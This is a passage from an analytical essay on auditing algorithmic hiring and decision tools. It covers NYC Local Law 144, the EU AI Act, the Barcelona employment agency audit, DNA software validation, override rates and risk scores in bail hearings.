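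Article 22 may yet change. The European Commission proposed restructuring it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. But a compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### The EU AI Act's exemption and its oversight duties

The EU AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption can apply if the system does a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications, improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

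Under the same article, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if the vendor argues that a ranked list is merely preparatory because the recruiter makes the choice. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. This covers software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, so it is the same whichever recruiter uses it.

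The law therefore requires that the recruiter be free to ignore the ranking, and this freedom does not exempt the system. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence), and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave the recruiter an hour to read 200 applications could be in breach, even if its written policy allowed the recruiter to overrule the software.

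These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, the Council adopted the amendment on 29 June and it entered into force on 27 July. Galdón-Clavell notes that the deadline for high-risk hiring systems is now 2 December 2027.

### California's two definitions

California has two sets of rules that differ on which tools they cover. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment discrimination regulations, effective October 2025, to define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment. A ranked list facilitates both recruiters' decisions, so the regulations cover both uses. They do not require an audit, but in a discrimination case, whether the tool was tested for bias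 can count for or against the employer.

The California Privacy Protection Agency uses a much narrower definition in its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

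The careful recruiter meets these conditions if someone has explained what the scores mean, but the hurried recruiter arguably does not, at least for the applicants whose files he or she never opened. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision, so it might have applied to more uses of the list. The agency removed that wording in 2025 after businesses and the governor objected to the cost of the rules.

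### Why legislators set a threshold

Some threshold is hard to avoid, because without one an audit law could apply to a spreadsheet that sorts applications by date. DCWP excludes software that only translates or transcribes text, and the AI Act exempts narrow procedural tasks for a similar reason. Regulators also have limited staff, and employers could spend the money for an audit on checking a more influential tool.

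DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* reproduces the public comments from New York's rule-making, in which employers raised practical objections. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and needed data analytics to process them. It objected in particular to giving applicants ten business days' notice. Another commenter argued that human screening is worse than software because a recruiter glances at a CV for ten seconds and records no reasons. A law that burdens only software could push employers back towards human screening, which nobody audits.

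A threshold based on weight can also encourage employers to give people a larger role. Wright and colleagues (2024) concede this in *Null Compliance*, but they would prefer a law that covers any system producing a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result. Their proposal would make the careful recruiter's company pay for an audit of a list that hardly affects its hiring, but outsiders would know which companies had to have an audit. The New York approach is reasonable only if somebody can check the weight employers say they give their tools, and the evidence so far suggests that nobody does.

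### What a missing audit shows

Wright and colleagues looked for the law's effects a few months after it began. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mainly from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so it overrepresents professional jobs. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see any notices employers sent only to applicants.

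In the whole sample, 18 employers had posted audit reports, 13 had posted notices about the use of a tool, and only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not mean that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have correctly concluded that its tool carries too little weight for the rule to cover it. It may also have misjudged the rule, be unaware of it, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Or it may have paid for an audit and then withheld an embarrassing result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer complied or broke the law.

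The same problem affects estimates for the whole city. If only the 14 employers with a posted audit used covered tools, then every covered employer among the 267 had posted one. If a fifth of the 267 used them, about 53 employers owed an audit and 39 had failed to post it. The study's data are consistent with either case. Galdón-Clavell describes the study's 5% posting rate as a share of "covered employers", but it is a share of all the employers sampled.

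The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. This is some evidence that the law changed behaviour, though stopping also meant that the audits no longer covered the tool.

### What the published audits measure

Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct reports, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8.

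The two results are closer than they look because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, each of which can contain many ratios. The city's model tables have 23 rows, for sex, race and combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, as in the smaller study, and the ratios were independent, about 42% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios will be due to small group sizes. None of the low ratios in the larger study came from a comparison by sex alone.

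Published audit results may also be better than typical ones. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Local Law 144 does not prohibit a tool with a low ratio, but publishing a low ratio can provide evidence for a lawsuit under another law. A company might prefer to risk the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. The federal government has since turned against liability for unequal effects, which has weakened this motive for withholding an audit.

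The ratios are even less certain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratios by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group at a time. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.90, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would drop to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. If it had selected all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

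On this extreme assumption, 70% of the testable ratios might be below 0.8. Assuming instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones lowers that share to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it is still too high to support a confident claim of fairness.

The law's measure for scoring tools also works poorly for the hurried recruiter, because auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. Suppose the 200 applicants are 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women are in the top half. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the recruiter stops at twentieth place, and the top twenty are 15 men and 5 women, women reach the recruiter at only a third of the rate of men, and the audit would not detect it. For tools that select candidates, however, the rule lets auditors count the people who move forward after the tool's use, which can capture the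 effect of a recruiter's choices as well as the software's output.

Pooling data can also hide a disparity. Auditors may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's worked example appears to merge different positions as well. The table shows how a tool could pass a pooled audit while favouring men for both jobs.

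| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 250 (52%) | 105 of 250 (42%) | 1.24 |

Women look better off in the pooled figures because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Men are now the group selected less often, with an impact ratio of 0.81, so the tool passes. The Barcelona audit found a milder version of this in real records. Overall, outcomes for men and women did not differ significantly, but for jobs in the middle salary range the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men.

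Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to share results from the same analyses. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An employer that posts such an audit can satisfy the duty to publish without revealing anything about how the tool treats people.

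### The official review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Both examined only audits that employers had chosen to publish, so the comparison doesn't show how many employers wrongly published nothing.

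DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the test calls went to the wrong place. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites complaints about employers that used a covered tool without the required audit, summary or notices. But an applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool, and is even less likely to know how heavily the recruiter weighted its ranking.

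DLA Piper reports that DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency agreed to route complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Watching a recruiter work through a ranked list would give an investigator at least some evidence of how much weight the recruiter gives the ranking.

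## Testing the tool alone: the case for it and what it misses

An auditor who tests only the tool can run the same 1,000 CVs through it twice and expect the same scores, provided the vendor has not changed the software in between. If the impact ratio is 0.72, a second auditor can repeat the test to check the figure. An auditor can also run the same test on a rival vendor's tool and compare the results. It is clear who has to fix a low ratio, because only the vendor can change the software. All of this becomes harder once the audit includes recruiters, who get tired, change jobs and may behave better when watched.

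Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue for audits with this kind of precision. They model these on financial audits, in which an auditor checks a company's accounts against published standards and gives an opinion that investors can use. In a "criterion audit", an independent auditor decides whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. The auditor breaks those requirements down into criteria, and must be able to observe or verify each one and give an unambiguous answer. The company submits evidence, and the auditor checks it, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation. The published report states which criteria the system met and gives the auditor's overall opinion.

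A precise, narrow scope should make audits easier to compare, and a standard procedure should make them cheaper. Many organisations use dozens or hundreds of algorithms, so the cost of each audit affects how many are audited. All the authors work for BABL AI, a firm that sells audits under Local Law 144, so they have a stake in this argument.

Specific audits also seem to lead to more change. Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others, and found that those with a diffuse scope tended to have less effect. One success they cite is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. It led to improvements in those programs. Critics complained that ORCAA's audit of HireVue was too general to support any specific demand. Birhane and colleagues also warn that a very narrow audit can hide wider causes. Their evidence is a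 set of documented cases, and they acknowledge that an audit's effect is hard to measure.

Auditors who cannot obtain the software lose some of these advantages, even when they test only the tool. On social media, they use automated accounts or recruit people, and record what the platform shows them. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, current audits can be hard to reproduce and their results may soon go out of date. Auditors can repeat a test only if they can keep the software from changing, which usually requires the vendor's cooperation.

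### Clear criteria for more than the software

Audit criteria can be precise about an organisation as well as its software. For Local Law 144, Lam, Lange and colleagues wrote 14 criteria, and only eight of them concern impact ratios, which are all that the law explicitly requires. Three concern governance: the company must have someone accountable for the risk of bias, must define that person's duties, and must show that the person has carried them out. The last three cover whether the company has done a proper risk assessment. An auditor can use evidence to judge whether a company meets these six criteria.

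They also describe how the parts should inform each other. If the risk assessment notes that the software spreads candidates over several pages and that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, the auditor who reads it should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, since a ratio based on the whole list may measure the wrong thing. This is a real advance on computing ratios alone, but confirming that a company has thought about its recruiters does not measure what the recruiters do.

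The market may not support even this much. Lam, Lange and colleagues write that little stops an auditor from making an audit easy to pass, or a company from looking for an auditor who does so. An auditor who adds six criteria that the law does not require has to compete with others who leave them out. Lam, Lange and colleagues also concede that if a law's requirements are too restrictive, criteria derived from them become a checklist.

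### The framing trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, object to drawing the boundary around the tool alone. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues think this habit misleads researchers who want to make algorithms fair. Researchers fall into the paper's "framing trap" when they promise fairness but model only part of the system in which people expect it to hold.

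"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames. Within the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks only how accurately the model predicts the labels in its data. Within the data frame, the researcher also questions the inputs and outputs, and can compare groups and look for bias in the labels. Most research on fair algorithms uses the data frame, as does an auditor who computes a tool's impact ratio. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output.

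Their main example is a score that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The tool produces the score, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges do not always follow the score, and the guarantee does not cover decisions that depart from it.

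Even if a tool recommends detention at equal rates for two groups, a judge who applies the same threshold to everyone can still detain them at unequal rates. Suppose the tool recommends detention for scores of 7 or more out of 10, and 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants score that high. But 20 of the Black defendants and only 10 of the white defendants score 9 or more. A judge who finds the tool too strict and detains only people who score 9 or more will detain Black defendants at twice the rate of white defendants. An auditor who tested the tool at its recommended threshold would have reported no disparity.

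Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, and that applying the word to a tool by itself is a category error. The example shows that equal recommendations do not guarantee equal decisions, which is not enough to support their conclusion. A tool's results can still be informative, because if a score rates one group too high, that group will suffer unless judges correct for it.

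In practice they ask for less than this conclusion implies. They accept that nobody can model every person and institution around a tool, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and telling readers which parts the evaluation covered.

### How the impact ratios of separate stages combine

When each stage of a hiring process removes some candidates, we can calculate how the boundary of the audit affects the result. Suppose women pass the tool at rate *w₁* and men at rate *m₁*, and reviewers then select women at rate *w₂* and men at rate *m₂* from those who passed. Women get through the whole process at rate *w₁w₂* and men at rate *m₁m₂*, so the overall ratio of women's rate to men's is the product of the ratios at the two stages, (*w₁*/*m₁*) × (*w₂*/*m₂*).

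| Ratio at the tool | Ratio at the reviewers | Ratio for the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.825 |

If two stages have ratios of 0.90 and 0.85, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it with an overall ratio of 0.765. *Science and Technology Studies*, a textbook chapter, summarizes this as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". The shortfall grows with the number of stages. Five stages at 0.95 each give an overall ratio of 0.77, though hardly any auditor would object to 0.95 at a single stage.

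The tool fails with a ratio of 0.75 and the whole process passes with 1.10, so an agency that applied the "bottom line" provision would usually take no action over the tool. The defect still matters, because the women the tool rejected gain nothing when reviewers favour other women. The disparity would also return if the employer replaced the reviewers with people who had no such preference. These are reasons to measure each stage as well as the whole process.

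Multiplying the ratios works only if both use the same reference group. In the second row of the table, the group selected most often changes from men to women. Someone auditing the reviewers would therefore report a ratio of 0.91 for men, which is 1 divided by 1.10. Anyone who multiplied the two published figures would get 0.75 × 0.91, or 0.68, and wrongly conclude that the whole process fails.

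It also assumes that reviewers see only the candidates who passed the tool. Suppose instead that they see everyone. The tool passes 60% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.75. Reviewers then accept half of the candidates who passed and a tenth of those who did not, applying the same rates to men and women. Overall, 34% of men and 28% of women are accepted, a ratio of 0.82. The disparity shrinks because the tool rejected a larger share of women, so a larger share of women benefited when reviewers accepted some of the rejected candidates.

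### Seven stages at the Barcelona employment agency

The audit of Barcelona's public employment agency that Galdón-Clavell published in August 2026 tries to follow candidates through a whole process of this kind. The agency is called Barcelona Activa and its search platform TalentClue. The audit divides the work into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a single analyst.
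3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches the platform.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews these profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes a decision.

The data cover about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Over the whole process, men and women did almost equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hires, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell then looked at shortlisting by type of job.

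| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women had worse results for the better jobs. The vacancies they matched with also had minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those of the vacancies men matched with, and there was a gap of this kind in 15 of 20 sectors. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

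Galdón-Clavell concludes that an audit of the model's output would have found the system fair, and that only an audit of the whole pipeline could reveal these disparities. The evidence does not quite show this. The figure that suggests fairness compares registrations with hires, so it already covers the platform, the analysts and the employers, not just the model. The disparities appear when an auditor breaks the results down by type of job, which is possible whether the audit covers the whole pipeline or only the model.

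They also come from looking at shortlists instead of hires. Men had the advantage in shortlisting in every age group, before any division by salary or hours. An auditor needs records from the middle of the process to see this, which is a fair reason to measure the stages separately. But a real test of a narrow audit against a wide one would compare the profiles TalentClue returned with the analysts' final shortlists for the same vacancies.

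The audit comes closest to this when it compares women's share of matched candidates with their share of shortlisted candidates. In real estate and architecture, the share fell from 27.0% to 14.6%. It also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the remaining 15.

The data cannot show whether the platform or the analysts caused the disparities. TalentClue keeps its matching rules, its weights and any fairness tests it has run confidential, even from the agency. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. The data also leave out candidates' qualifications and experience, and differences in these could explain the disparities. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges all this and presents the disparities as unequal outcomes, not as the effect of any one component.

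The audit is less careful about full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people with. But a chart in the audit refers to the salary of the role "applied to", which suggests that candidates had some say. They may also have told the agency what hours they wanted.

There are further reasons to treat the exact figures with caution:

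- A quarter of the entries (24%) do not record the candidate's gender.
- The agency does not systematically learn what employers do with a shortlist, so its record of hires is probably incomplete.
- Analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall but at most 9.45% in any salary band. Either many entries have no salary, or the two figures count shortlisting differently.
- One person can appear in many entries, but the significance tests treat entries as independent and so probably overstate the certainty of the results.

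The audit's results are a problem for anyone who relies on a single test, because a test in 2017 would have led to a quite different report from one in 2022. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although no one documented a change to the model. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. That fall alone would have halved the gap, to a little over 3 points, so something else must account for the rest.

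Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, recommends continuous monitoring supported by outside evaluators, a service such firms could sell. Birhane and colleagues list the city of Barcelona among Eticas's clients, although an EU research grant paid for this audit. The audit covered all seven stages, but the grant limited it to questions of bias.

The audit's best-supported finding concerns the agency's missing search records. Testing the software alone would not have revealed how little the agency knew about its own searches. If the agency logged its searches, an auditor could give the same results to two analysts and find out how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the analysts.

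### DNA software and the analyst who operates it

Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. The software produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sample is if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the ratio considerably. US laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases.

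*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five reports of such tests with ASB 018, a standard that a US forensic science body published in 2020. All five concern STRmix, a program that laboratories have used in more than 690,000 cases, according to its developers. Jin and colleagues found that all five audits complied with the standard on its most permissive reading but fell short of its purpose, partly because of where they drew the boundary of the system.

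The standard requires laboratories to evaluate the analyst's inputs, but it defines the system as "software, or software and hardware" and has separate requirements for the software's accuracy and the effect of the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can therefore measure accuracy with perfect inputs, then change the inputs in another exercise and note that the likelihood ratio changes. It never has to measure how accurate the results are with its own analysts' inputs.

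Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland had prepared their own samples, so they knew the true number of contributors and entered it when they tested the software. New York City's laboratory used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. In some of these cases the software then failed to identify a person whose DNA was in the sample. Tests that use the true number therefore show how the software performs with a correct input, which the New York analysts supplied for at most 15 of the 40 samples.

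Three of the five audits used analysts' estimates, so not all of them tested the software alone. But the New York report stated, and relied on, the claim that a trained analyst would notice certain odd results, correct the settings and run the software again. That may well be true, but the laboratory did not give analysts any odd results to see how many they caught.

Focusing on the software also did not produce the clear criteria that defenders of narrow audits hope for. According to the reports, likelihood ratios for true contributors should be "high", but the reports give no threshold. Maryland's laboratory found that the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of non-contributors and missed up to 16% of true contributors, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". None of the five used the errors it found to identify types of sample for which analysts should not use the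 software.

Such limits can decide a case. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested. This strongly supports testing the tool precisely, since a judge can apply a stated limit without knowing anything about the analyst. In *United States v. Anderson*, however, the court treated compliance with standards, including those of the body that issued ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence. If an audit can comply with such standards without testing the analyst, compliance is a weaker reason to admit the evidence than it appears.

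About 90 US laboratories use STRmix, but Jin and colleagues had a sample of only five reports, all from the one public repository they knew of. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. Official assessors might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five authors often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, so they know laboratory practice unusually well but also have a professional interest in its faults.

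### An experiment on the algorithm and its users

Auditors can include people and still run a controlled test. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, did this for online advertising (this Lam is not the BABL AI author). In an ordinary algorithm audit, researchers vary the software's inputs and record its outputs. Lam, Pandit and colleagues also varied the outputs and recorded how people responded, to find out whether personalised advertising works as well as advertisers assume.

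The researchers paid participants to install a browser extension. For a week it recorded the advertisements each person received. The researchers then paired the participants at random, and for a second week the extension showed each person the advertisements meant for their partner. This preserved a realistic mix of advertisements and removed only the personal targeting. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 finished both weeks.

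The swap made the advertisements less appealing. On a seven-point scale, participants' average interest fell from 3.89 to 2.74, and their sense that the advertisements represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Participants also rated individual advertisements before and after the second week. Their interest in those aimed at their partner rose by about 17%, while their interest in those aimed at themselves hardly changed. Part of the advantage of targeted advertising may therefore come from familiarity, since people see the same kinds of advertisement repeatedly. An auditor who looked only at the effect of the swap would have concluded that targeting works and missed the possible role of familiarity.

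The evidence for familiarity is weaker than the evidence that the swap reduced interest. Across all the advertisements, interest did not change significantly between the two weeks, and the increase appeared only when the researchers separated people's own advertisements from their partners'. Everyone took part in the swap, so no comparison group kept its usual advertisements. Participants clicked on only 123 of more than 300,000 advertisements, too few to show whether the change would matter to an advertiser.

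*Sociotechnical Audits* answers part of the case for testing the tool alone, because other researchers could repeat its experiment and the results could have contradicted the researchers' expectations. But the experiment took far more effort than querying an algorithm, and it depended on people who could consent to the change. An employer could hardly shuffle the rankings of real applicants to see whether recruiters noticed, although an auditor could do so with invented applicants.

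### How many evaluations stop at the model

Few researchers do ecosystem audits. Going by the percentages that Birhane and colleagues give for 337 abstracts, about 212 describe audits of a product, model or algorithm and 46 describe audits of a dataset. Another 64 discuss auditing without auditing anything. The remaining 15 describe ecosystem audits, which make up about 5% of the 273 actual audits.

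Galdón-Clavell cites two other surveys that reach similar conclusions. In 2025 Rismani and colleagues examined 791 measures for evaluating AI and found that most concern models and their outputs. Weidinger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that AI safety evaluators focus on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people use it or how it affects society.

The 5% figure probably exaggerates the imbalance. Birhane and colleagues searched mainly computing conferences and left out sociology and economics journals, which might well publish studies of how judges or caseworkers use a score. They also placed each paper only in its best-fitting category, so a product audit that included interviews with users would still count as a product audit. About 13 of the 212 abstracts in that category mention interviews, workshops or similar methods, almost as many as there are ecosystem audits in the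 whole sample.

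## Human overseers as part of what is audited

Organisations that use an algorithm for serious decisions about people usually have someone check its output. An audit of the tool alone will overstate the harm if this person catches most of the tool's mistakes, and understate it if they accept the mistakes or replace sound recommendations with worse decisions. Researchers have found overseers doing each of these things, so an auditor has to examine the overseers in each case.

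### What an overseer needs in order to correct a tool

Suppose software flags a benefit claim as likely fraud because the claimant's address appears on several other claims. A caseworker who knows that the address is a hostel can see that the flag is probably a mistake. To correct it, she needs that information, enough time to look for it, the skill to see why it matters, the authority to approve the claim, and some incentive to do so.

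Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research that links time pressure and complex tasks to automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research finding that people can lose skill once a machine does part of their job. Training helps less than one might expect, since automation bias persists even after people are explicitly told to check the machine. In some experiments, explaining the algorithm's output made people trust its wrong recommendations more.

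The caseworker's authority and incentives depend on her employer. If she needs a supervisor's signature only when she disagrees with the software, agreeing is less work. She may also have to answer for paying a fraudulent claim, while a genuine claimant she turned away may never complain.

Automation bias leads overseers to make errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software raised no alert. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, where people tend to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Warning staff about automation bias could therefore make some of them worse at the job.

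### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that overseers reject, is the easiest thing to measure. Some regulators already use it as a sign of real oversight. Green cites European and British guidance under which decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

The rate at which overseers reject a tool's recommendations does not show whether they rejected the right ones. Suppose a tool flags 100 claims as fraudulent and 70 of them are, so its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 70%. Three caseworkers each review all 100 claims and reject 30 flags. Each caseworker's precision is the share of the flags they uphold that are correct.

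| Caseworker | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate | Officer precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every mistake | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30% | 100% |
| Rejects at random | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 30% | 70% |
| Rejects only correct flags | 0 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 30% | 57% |

More generally, let *p* be the tool's precision, *a* the share of wrong flags that the overseer rejects, and *b* the share of correct flags that she rejects. The override rate is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. The precision of the flags she accepts is *p*(1 − *b*) divided by *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*), which is higher than the tool's precision exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. An overseer therefore improves precision only if she rejects wrong flags at a higher rate than correct ones, regardless of her overall override rate.

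Officer precision can also mislead, because a caseworker who upheld only the single most blatant fraud would score 100% while letting 69 others through. An auditor should therefore report *a* and *b* alongside it. None of these measures covers claims that the tool failed to flag, so the auditor also needs a sample of unflagged cases.

A high override rate can be hard to interpret. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a tool for disability benefit applications from 2020 to 2024. It matched only 35% of cases correctly and staff had to correct the other 65%, according to Big Brother Watch's *Unreliable AI usage by DWP* (2025). This correction rate is strong evidence that the tool was poor, but weaker evidence that oversight was good unless somebody also checked the corrections.

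Agreement can be just as ambiguous, because a judge who never reads a risk score will still agree with it in many cases by coincidence. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk score for sentencing.

The better measures all require the auditor to know when the tool was right, which is sometimes impossible. If a judge jails a defendant whom the tool rated as safe to release, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court. One solution is for the auditor to plant cases with known answers among the real ones and count how many mistakes the overseers catch. The auditor can also show the tool's recommendation in some randomly chosen cases, withhold it in the rest, and compare the decisions.

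### Risk scores in experiments and bail hearings

Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested human oversight using recruits from an online labour market. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 people each read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again if released. People who saw a risk score made better estimates than people who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. They could not tell when the score was accurate. They also responded to it unevenly, in ways that raised estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

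In a later experiment, published in 2021 as *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a risk score made participants in the bail task more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. It made participants in the government loan task more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. An auditor who checked only whether the score improved people's predictions would have missed both effects.

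These participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect any defendant's freedom. More importantly, the short profiles they read contained little that the algorithm had not already used. Without the first item on the caseworker's list, information that the tool does not have, they had little chance of improving on the score by departing from it.

Judges do have such information, but the evidence from Kentucky is discouraging. In 2011 the state required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. It found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for different trends between regions. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), however, found that the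 racial gap grew after the change. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the two causes Albright identified: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In both studies, judges often declined to release people with favourable scores.

This is unsurprising given judges' incentives. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the press may blame the judge, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have caused no trouble.

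Averages also hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated how well individual bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. An audit that reported one figure for the whole court would not identify the judges whose methods the others could learn from.

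The strongest design is a randomised trial in Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) set out the method and found in early data that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A further analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model would have made them less accurate.

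### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores most reports from 1 to 20, using public agencies' records on the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

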